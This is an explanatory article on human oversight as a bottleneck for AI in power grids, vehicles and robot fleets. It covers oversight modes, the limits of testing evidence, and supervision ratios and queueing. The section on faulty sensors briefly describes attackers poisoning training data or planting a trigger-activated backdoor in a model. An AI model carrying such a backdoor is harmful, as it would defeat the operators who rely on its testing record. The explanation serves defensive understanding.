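# Human oversight as a bottleneck in deploying AI in physical and infrastructure settings

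## What human oversight means when software runs physical equipment

Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let a person understand, approve, interrupt or override what an automated system does. Software now proposes or carries out actions in power grids, cars, robots, factories and data centres, and in most of these settings a person still has to approve the action, watch the machine, or rescue it when it gets stuck. Companies keep that person mainly for safety and accountability, and sometimes because the law requires it. But people read and decide far more slowly than software runs, and each person can attend to only so many machines, so oversight can become the bottleneck that limits what the rest of the system can do.

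*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. Oversight can happen away from the machine, as when developers study weeks of data and retrain a model, or compliance officers enforce a regulation or a contract. The operator usually faces the tightest limits, because they have to keep pace with the machine as it works.

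### A proposal to switch a power line

The planning desk of a high-voltage grid is a simple example of this arrangement. Much of Germany's wind power comes from the north and from offshore, while the large centres of demand are in the west and south, so the lines between them are often at risk of overload. Grid companies usually respond by paying power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. Operators can also redirect power by rearranging switches, which costs almost nothing by comparison. Disconnecting a line spreads its power over others. Splitting a busbar, the conductor in a substation to which the lines attach, turns one junction into two and also changes the flows.

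Planners now find such rearrangements by hand, from experience. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool that searches for them. The tool changes switch settings at random, keeps the promising results and changes those again, testing tens of thousands of layouts a second with a simplified calculation of power flows. It then filters the remaining layouts with a fuller calculation. It scores each layout by how far the lines would exceed their limits after the loss of any one line, generator or other component. The planner receives a set of proposals that strike different balances between relieving the overload and limiting the amount of switching. In May 2026, planners at two European grid companies were testing the tool.

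A proposal takes effect only after the planner has reviewed and accepted it, which takes time. In Germany the manual version of this step takes about 45 minutes, and Belgian operators aim for under 30. Westerbeck and colleagues therefore limited the computation to 15 minutes, which leaves a Belgian planner less than 15 minutes to review the results. The tool also skips short-circuit currents and dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down again after a disturbance), because calculating them for so many candidates would take too long. Operators run those calculations themselves if they think it necessary.

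### Four modes of oversight

This planner is *in the loop*, which means the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes this mode and three others, and suggests where each belongs in critical infrastructure. The last column of the table follows from the paper's definitions.

| Mode | What the person does | Example | If the person does nothing |
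|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Restoring service after an outage | The action does not happen |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance | The action goes ahead |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and escalation rules | Managing a large-scale failure or cyberattack | The system keeps acting within the limits already set |
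| Human out of the loop | Takes no part in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds | The action goes ahead, with preset safeguards as the only check |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the line between *in* and *on* the loop as the crucial one. It is easy to blur because both arrangements put a qualified person in front of a screen. The difference matters when that person is on the telephone or unsure. With a human in the loop, the system needs approval, so everything stops and the result is delay. A human on the loop can only interrupt, so the action proceeds and any error goes uncaught. To prevent the error, that person has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the physical effect arrives, in whatever time the equipment allows.

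Requiring human approval isn't always safer. If a failure is already spreading from line to line, waiting for approval does harm, so Sharma and Pursiainen would leave the fastest stabilising actions to machines. Their proposed allocation of oversight modes draws on standards and earlier literature, and they did not measure how the modes perform. They also expect real systems to mix modes or switch between them. Grid companies already mix them. A protective relay cuts off a faulty line in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission, while a planner reviews the next day's switching.

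Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has moved one task from the first mode to the second. Its operators must keep generation and consumption equal at every moment, and they buy "control energy" to cover any gap. At first, an in-house AI tool only recommended what to activate. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and the company brought interns into the control centre to increase usage. The tool now activates control energy automatically, and operators regularly check the results. Steiner, who writes for the company, gives no figures for errors or savings, so the case provides little evidence about whether the change was safe.

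### The control loop and what learned AI changes

All this equipment belongs to *operational technology*, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology. The category includes building management, fire control and door access systems as well as industrial controls, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies.

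Most equipment run by software operates in the same loop. A sensor measures something, such as the current in a line. A controller, a program or a person compares the reading with what it should be and decides what to do. An actuator, such as a circuit breaker, a valve or a motor, carries out the decision. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. An approval step comes between the decision and the actuator, while a supervisor on the loop monitors the process and can intervene.

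The number of steps between a piece of software and the actuator matters. Engineers picture an industrial site as a stack, with sensors and actuators at the bottom, then local controllers, then the supervisory systems that operators watch, and business networks at the top. CISA finds predictive machine learning mostly in the operational layers and large language models mostly in the business layers, where they may work on exported data. A technician can catch a bad maintenance forecast before it leads to damage, but a bad command from a local controller goes directly to the valve.

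Machines controlled physical equipment without people long before machine learning. A relay opens a breaker when the current passes a threshold. Factory controllers follow ladder logic, a notation in which engineers write rules as rows of conditions and outputs. Conventional automation can fail, but an engineer can read the rule, predict what the device will do, and test it. Supervising it mostly means maintaining it and knowing when the rule doesn't fit the situation.

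A learned AI model is fitted to data, and nobody writes down the rule it follows, so a supervisor who sees an odd output has trouble telling a fault from a good idea. The model can also get worse without any part of it breaking. CISA warns of drift, in which accuracy falls as conditions at the plant move away from the training data. Developers of language models usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different outputs. The supervisor therefore has to keep judging individual outputs, and a good record last year is weaker evidence than it would be for a relay. In voluntary guidance, CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone in the control room notices.

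The switching tool from the planning desk fits neither description neatly. It learns nothing from data, and a planner can rerun the power-flow calculation behind any of its proposals. But like learned AI, it tends to produce unfamiliar answers, which take time to check even when anyone can verify them. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, had this problem with a similar tool. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that simple switching strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, but that a new set every day risked overloading the operators, who had to understand each strategy thoroughly before using it. TenneT settled for a fixed shortlist and planned to revise it about once a month.

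### What an effective overseer needs

Putting a person in one of these positions doesn't guarantee that the person can do any good there. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives only the appearance of it.
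- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the likely result of stepping in. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, add fatigue and threats from another person.
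- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A saboteur fails this condition outright, and Ditz and colleagues note that poor working conditions can wear it away in anyone.

This is a conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues accept that other definitions of effectiveness are possible. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they have power, knowledge and self-control. Someone who lacks any one of these isn't morally responsible, even if their job description makes them responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues warn about this arrangement, in which an organisation gives a person responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

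The grid planner does very well on causal power. The switches stay as they are unless a person acts, and refusing a proposal is a real option because the next step in the process, redispatch, can deal with the overload, though this costs money. At TenneT, the operators make every decision themselves and direct the switching by telephone.

The weak point in human oversight of GridOptions is how much the planner knows. The tool supplies line loadings, but short-circuit and stability studies depend on the planner's judgement and the minutes left. The best evidence on operators comes from *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), which tested all eight senior operators who use GridOptions on 11 small tasks in the control room. None of them failed, and four needed no help. Two had a question only about the substation drawings, which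 show the exact switches to operate, and two needed help more often. The operators' trust in the tool averaged 69 out of 100. The test included no poor suggestions from the tool, so it shows that operators can find their way around the proposals but not whether they would catch a bad one.

Self-control seems less of a worry because the planner reviews proposals ahead of time instead of monitoring a system through long, quiet periods. The evidence is thin, though. Three TenneT operators rated their workload as minimal, but two of them were chosen because they had done well in the earlier session, and none were tested under stress.

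A grid planner has every reason to want a secure grid, but it is harder to say whether that motivation would survive a working life of checking proposals. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Exam grading is very different from control-room work, but in both cases experts review work they would once have done themselves.

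So unless the planner finds time for the extra studies, their acceptance is real oversight only of what the tool displays, and is closer to trust for what it leaves out.

### Three kinds of bottleneck

People use "bottleneck" for three different limits, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

At a planning desk where each decision waits for a person, faster software helps less than one might expect. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a learned agent that recommended switching actions in under a second on a simulated grid of 118 substations. A human operator then evaluated them. Once the computation takes a second, human review accounts for nearly all the remaining delay, so making the computation ten times faster would barely be noticeable.

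*Staff numbers cap the number of machines.* Even if a driverless car handles nearly every moment of a trip alone and few decisions wait for a person, its operator may still need a certain number of people on duty for the fleet. The useful measure is the supervision ratio, the number of machines in service per supervisor on duty. At a ratio of five, a company with ten supervisors on duty can run 50 machines, and adding one more requires another supervisor or a higher ratio. This limit matters little to a grid planner, who looks after one grid, but it can determine whether a fleet of vehicles or robots makes money.

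*Deployment waits for approval.* In these cases the system may be ready, or nearly ready, but a regulator, a manager or the operators have yet to accept it. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, are holding back wider use at electricity companies. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. PJM, which operates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, has ruled out autonomy for now. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," its strategy chief wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

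Getting operators to accept an automated system can take longer than building it. Swissgrid's tool for activating control energy began as a set of master's theses. When the first prototype appeared, operators who had done this work for decades saw no reason why a machine should do it better. The teams then agreed to simply try it, and they brought the automatic version into service between January and May 2025.

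## Why a person is still kept in charge

There are five main reasons to keep a person in charge of software that runs physical equipment. The software may encounter events unlike anything in its training. Nobody has enough test evidence about very rare disasters. Some damage is permanent, and sensors or data can be wrong. Finally, someone has to have the authority to make certain decisions and answer for them. All five reasons assume that the person can help, and for several of them that assumption is weak.

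### Events unlike the training data

A learned model works best in situations that resemble its training data. Sharma and Pursiainen (March 2026) argue that infrastructure keeps producing situations that don't. Its parts depend on one another, so a small fault can spread and grow, and failures in electricity and communications networks affect almost everything else. A power cut might disable the phone masts that repair crews rely on, which prolongs the power cut. The exact sequence may never have happened before, and so may not be in any training set. In some crises people can work out cause and effect only afterwards, and in others they can't work it out at all.

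Sharma and Pursiainen call this systemic surprise. They think more advanced technology won't remove it, because it comes from how the infrastructure fits together. When such an event occurs, a model may do nothing, fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People are better at understanding an unfamiliar situation and judging which goals now matter most, and they can improvise from past experience.

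But people also fail in novel emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that under stress and information overload, people make more errors of judgment, notice less and tolerate less complexity. AI tools can make this worse by sending operators a stream of alerts. Some grid failures spread too fast for anyone to react.

The argument is conceptual, and Sharma and Pursiainen don't compare people with AI systems in the same crisis. They give good reasons to expect a model to fail sometimes, but they don't show that the person in the control room would do better. That probably depends a lot on the time available. The human advantages they describe would matter in a crisis that unfolds over several hours, when a team has time to call people, argue and try things.

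### Too little test evidence about rare disasters

Anyone who wants to remove the human supervisor has to show that the machine will hardly ever cause a disaster when it runs unsupervised. When failures are very rare, showing this takes an enormous amount of testing.

If a machine fails at a constant rate of *r* times an hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*). Butler and Finelli use this exponential model for aircraft and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a machine runs for *n* hours without failing, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made the chance of this less than 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

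*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. A surgeon with 300 trouble-free operations can rule out only a complication rate above about 1%.

For machines, the rule gives these testing times:

| Claim: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One machine, running day and night | 1,000 identical machines |
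|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A fleet of 1,000 machines running all year accumulates 8.8 million hours, so even a rate of one failure in 10 million hours would mean nearly one failure a year on average. The table assumes that no failures occur during the test. If one does, supporting the same claim takes about 47 million hours instead of 30 million.

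Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the gains in reliability tend to shrink as testing continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses the failures of a command and control system during testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, and those that remain can be very rare. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

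Those hours also have to come from the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad repair has no limit. Running the new version for a long time as well seems to be the only way to become confident in it. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for self-driving cars, holds that any change to the code invalidates the accident statistics. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows that the trend across versions may add some confidence, but still calls for some road testing of each one. A company that retrains its model every few weeks may therefore never build up a long record for any version.

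Evidence that a machine is safe also weakens when its surroundings change, even if its software stays the same, because the failure rate depends on how often the machine meets situations it handles badly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a mild case, in which a car has driven around a city in winter and now drives there in summer. Difficult situations fall from 14% of the total to 9%, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The method is deliberately pessimistic, and a less cautious one would carry over more of the evidence. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

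Simulation can supply many of the missing test hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive testing feasible. But the simulator may be wrong, and so may the program that marks each answer right or wrong. Simulated hours are as good as real ones only if dangerous situations occur about as often as they do in the world, and developers can't program in events that nobody has thought of.

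Simulation shortens testing much more for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it 360,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that proving a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on such a flight would take over a million years of testing at normal speed. For a system with one input a day, testing would take about 16 months if each case ran in a tenth of a second. They consider even 16 months optimistic, since slower systems usually do more work on each input. A grid planning tool resembles the slow system, while a car is much closer to the flight computer.

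Records of real operation can also mislead safety assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can overrule a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. If the log records that the monitor made an error, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, nobody knows whether it needed to brake. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on their model. Human supervisors create the same difficulty, because each time they step in, nobody sees what the machine would have done alone.

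An obvious objection is that people don't meet such a standard either. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that surgery is so prone to human failure that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Testing is much more manageable if the system only has to do better than a person, and driving is now a good example.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports an estimate by RAND, a US research institute, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. This is the same 3/*n* rule, applied to miles instead of hours. Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles by then, too few for any useful comparison of injuries or deaths.

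Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that its cars had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars can still request guidance from remote staff, so this record reflects some human help, but it is strong evidence that they don't need a driver behind the wheel on those roads.

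The record is less informative about new places and rarer events. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. If evidence from other cities didn't carry over, even having no events of a given type in Atlanta would only show that they happen less than once in 2.9 million miles. The cars also share software, so a hidden fault could affect many of them at once, which is much less likely with human drivers.

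One option is to deploy AI in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to keep the early risk small and expand deployment as safe operation builds confidence. Under this approach, a shortage of evidence is a reason to keep a person in charge for a while, and how long depends on how rare and serious the feared event is.

### Damage that nobody can undo

An operator can reconnect a power line but can't repair a burnt-out transformer by reversing the last command. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, December 2026) contrasts a bank, where a failed AI model may send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed AI-enabled control system may cut off power and water.

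The risk grows when AI carries out a series of actions. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that errors can accumulate from step to step and that some steps may have irreversible effects. Requiring a person's approval just before such a step gives them a chance to catch an error before the AI acts.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, and they worry that this will leave people fewer chances to step in as events unfold or to reverse course. They also expect AI itself to become difficult and expensive to remove, so they want safeguards in place now. They compare it to the internet, which utilities began connecting their systems to in the 1990s and which has exposed them to cyber threats ever since. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. A utility that no longer employs anyone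 who can run the plant by hand can't return to manual operation at short notice, even if its emergency plan depends on doing so.

A person's approval doesn't make an action easier to reverse. It helps only if the approver can spot the mistake in the time available, and waiting for approval can cause permanent damage when a failure is already spreading. For a danger that engineers can specify in advance, such as too much pressure in a pipe, a hard limit on what the machine can do may protect better than a tired reviewer. The case for human approval is strongest for unusual decisions that can wait and that a person can check.

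### Sensors and data that may be wrong

Even a very capable system makes bad decisions if its information about the equipment is wrong. Sensors wear out or stop working in dust and fog. Some robots map an unfamiliar place as they move through it and work out their position by matching what they see to landmarks they recorded earlier. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, a wrong match can cause errors in both the map and the robot's estimate of its position.

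An attacker can cause the error deliberately by poisoning the training data or planting a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Millions of hours of operation wouldn't reveal the backdoor unless the trigger came up. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by an industry group with an interest in the subject, warns that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers.

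A person can sometimes catch errors that the software misses. If a sensor shows a large tank emptying in a second, an experienced operator knows that can't happen and can ring someone at the site to check. In a control room, though, the operator usually relies on the same sensors as the software, so one false reading can mislead both.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly with unreliable speed readings. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots were there for this sort of emergency, but they had to take over suddenly, with bad information and very little time. To catch faulty data, a person needs an independent source of information and enough time to consult it.

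### Authority and responsibility

Some decisions require a person with the right to make them. During a severe power shortage, a grid company may have to cut off some customers to keep the system running. Software can calculate how much demand to shed, but it can't settle who should lose power. Sharma and Pursiainen would put a human in charge of such trade-offs because these require political, legal and ethical accountability.

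They also warn that handing operational decisions to AI makes it less clear whether the designers, the operators or the owners of the infrastructure are responsible. The same happens inside companies. At a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. Al-Refai and colleagues argue that accountability requires not only a named person in charge but also records that let investigators reconstruct what the system did, which version was running and who could have overridden it.

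The danger is that a company keeps a person in charge mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots were heavily blamed even though the automation had helped create the situation they faced.

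Under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, such an operator isn't morally responsible. A company that relies on one can name someone in the accident report but gains very little safety.

This is a serious objection to making the operator responsible, but somebody still has to be. It may make more sense to choose the executive who decides to deploy the system, sets its limits and can withdraw it. The executive has months and a budget to make these decisions, while the operator may have ten seconds to decide whether to press a stop button.

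### Which reasons better AI would weaken

Better AI would most weaken the argument that people are needed to handle surprises. Even if Sharma and Pursiainen are right that infrastructure will always produce new kinds of crisis, the choice between a person and a machine depends on which handles them better. A model that reasons well about unfamiliar situations could come to outperform a stressed operator, probably first in emergencies that leave people little time to think.

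Better models would help less when the data is faulty. A better model can compare more readings and notice when one doesn't fit, but it can't recover a fact that no sensor recorded, and attackers will have better AI as well.

The shortage of test evidence could get worse. A machine's failure rate takes longer to measure when failures are rarer, and because progress is rapid, companies keep replacing the version they have just tested. AI could help by building better simulators or by proving that software meets its specification. But as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may not match the real world.

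Even very good software cannot undo permanent damage. Better AI would make such damage less likely, but a company would still need evidence of that before removing the person who approves dangerous actions. Better AI would also strengthen the concern that Pendleton and colleagues raise, because more capable systems will displace more of the people who could step in.

The need for someone with authority would hardly change if the machine stopped making mistakes. Even with a perfect model of the grid, someone would need the right to decide whose power to cut, and the people who lost power would want to know who that was.

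## How waiting for a person limits speed and fleet size

Simple arithmetic shows how much waiting for approval slows a job and how many machines a given number of people can supervise.

### The limit on speed

Suppose a job takes one hour, and software makes a share *p* of it *k* times faster. The rest of the job, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*k*. The whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* hours, so:

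speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to calculate how much faster a program would run on many processors. As *k* grows, *p*/*k* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − *p*).

An engineer might spend 50 minutes working out a plan, which a colleague then reviews for 10 minutes. Software that does the engineer's part ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15, a fourfold gain. Software that does it a hundred times faster cuts the total to 10.5 minutes. Even instant software leaves the 10-minute review, so the gain can't exceed sixfold. At that point, only a shorter review could speed up the job further, and halving the review time would halve the total.

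Software that speeds up only a small part of the work speeds up the whole project much less. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in chip design, considers a project in which engineers spend a fifth of their time producing a candidate design. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235, and the factor would be only 1.25 even if the step took no time. The faster step may save no time at all if the design would have waited for a mandatory review anyway.

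Real gains can also fall short of the formula. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models on tasks divided among them in advance, and the speed-ups stayed below the theoretical bound even for tasks that split up easily. The formula also assumes that the human part takes as long as before, but reviewers may need longer when software gives them more to check. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at RTE, the French grid company, where operators can no longer "supervise everything" on dozens of screens as the grid grows more complex.

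One response is to use the extra speed to do more jobs instead of finishing each one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes this point about routine work. Doing more jobs helps only if they don't all need the same person. If each review takes ten minutes, one reviewer can approve at most six plans an hour, however many the software produces.

### How many machines one person can look after

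Researchers who study people working with robots use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines that one person can handle. It depends on two times:

- **Neglect time** is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level.
- **Interaction time** is how long a person needs to bring the machine back to that level, including the time to work out what is wrong.

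While one machine runs by itself, the person can help others. The number they can help is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first machine gives:

machines per person = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten robots. If it runs for 18 minutes, or needs only 30 seconds of help, the number rises to 19.

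In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a close variant of this formula by holding races in which eight people each used 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The fastest won money. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. People kept only 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, because these stopped at every obstacle. The average was 2.9 for robots that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that could plan a short route around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. The controls were the same throughout, so the gains came from more capable robots and easier surroundings.

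Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The figures were far too high, because in practice people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot. A more capable robot therefore saves little attention if its supervisor keeps checking on it.

The basic formula also assumes that the supervisor notices every problem immediately and is always free to deal with it. In practice, if two machines need help at the same time, one has to wait. Switching between machines takes time too, because the supervisor has to work out what the next one was doing. And sometimes the supervisor doesn't notice that a machine needs help.

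Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct for this by adding waiting time to interaction time:

machines per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the ten robots above waits an average of one minute for help, one person can look after only five or six of them.

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated combat drones in two half-hour sessions. The time lost while drones queued for a busy operator averaged 35 seconds, compared with 264 seconds lost because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Counting these waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator.

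The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but some operators focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The finding that inattention caused more delay than queueing is still important, because handling requests faster won't help when nobody has noticed the problem.

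### What newer experiments found

More recent tests also find limits, but these depend heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of a site, with up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could follow what was happening with five to ten drones. With more, they stopped keeping an overview and mostly reacted to alerts. The sample was small, but the pilots were experienced and used an interface designed for this purpose.

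The limit can be lower when several machines need help at once. In a simulation reported in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided one to four driverless cars through road works. All the requests arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. They could handle several cars at once, but their performance got worse. The researchers stopped at four cars because pilot tests had shown that four was already very demanding.

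Participants resolved the fewest requests when they drew routes with the mouse. At the default zoom, drawing a route took at least ten inputs per car, while picking one that the software suggested took at least three. Participants also preferred picking. In this way, a company can raise fan-out by changing how people give instructions, without making the car better at driving.

Dividing up the work may also help. *HELP* (2026) describes a robot-training system in which two people typically supervise 12 robots. One watches the robots on site and resets them. The other takes over by remote control when a robot needs help, so neither person has to both walk between robots and steer them.

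Sudden changes in the number of machines can make supervision harder. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding a few drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight at once reduced it. After a small reduction, people still tended to find the task harder than if the number had been low all along. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could usually detect a missing drone, so the task covers only part of a supervisor's job. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor who suddenly inherits a colleague's machines may do worse than we would expect from the new total alone.

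The number of machines may not be an operator's main burden. Research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 found that communication demands affected drone operators' workload more than the number of drones did, according to Commercial UAV News. Better alerts can help operators. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that people monitoring simulated ground and air vehicles reported better awareness when they received alerts by touch, with no increase in workload.

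### Why queues grow so quickly

Companies with large fleets can pool their staff, so each request goes to the next free assistant. The *arrival rate* is the number of requests an hour, and the *handling time* is how long an assistant spends on each. Multiplying the two gives the hours of work that arrive every hour. Dividing this by the number of assistants gives their *utilisation*, the share of time they are busy.

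Suppose a fleet of 3,000 machines has 70 assistants on duty, roughly the figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose also, using invented figures, that each request takes 30 seconds to answer and each machine sends two an hour. Each assistant can then answer 120 requests an hour, so the team can answer 8,400. It receives 6,000, so its utilisation is 71%.

Long waits begin before utilisation reaches 100%, because requests arrive irregularly. An assistant who is idle at 10:00 can't use that time to handle a rush at 10:05. When utilisation is low, assistants can clear the queue in the next quiet spell. Near full utilisation there are few quiet spells, so the queue from one rush is often still there when the next begins.

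With a single assistant, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is utilisation. This standard result assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly, with many short and a few long. At 50% utilisation the average wait equals the average handling time, and at 90% it is nine times as long.

For teams, call centres use the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller finds everyone busy. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, describes its use for estimating how many remote operators driverless cars would need. Applied to the imaginary fleet, the two formulas give these results:

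| Requests per machine per hour | Utilisation | Average wait if each assistant serves 43 machines alone | Requests that wait if 70 assistants share a queue | Average wait in the shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 71% | 75 seconds | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 2.52 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 29% | 1 second |
| 2.66 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 2.77 | 99% | 50 minutes | 90% | 39 seconds |

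Pooling helps a lot because 70 people are rarely all busy at once. The shared queue still reaches its limit at 2.8 requests per machine per hour, only 40% above the comfortable level. A software update that made the machines somewhat more cautious could use up all the spare capacity.

Even 71% may be too high for operators. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with a simulation of teams supervising robots, and also found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. A company that looks only at waiting times could therefore hire too few operators.

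If each machine sends four requests an hour, the team receives 12,000 an hour and can answer 8,400, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, or 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting.

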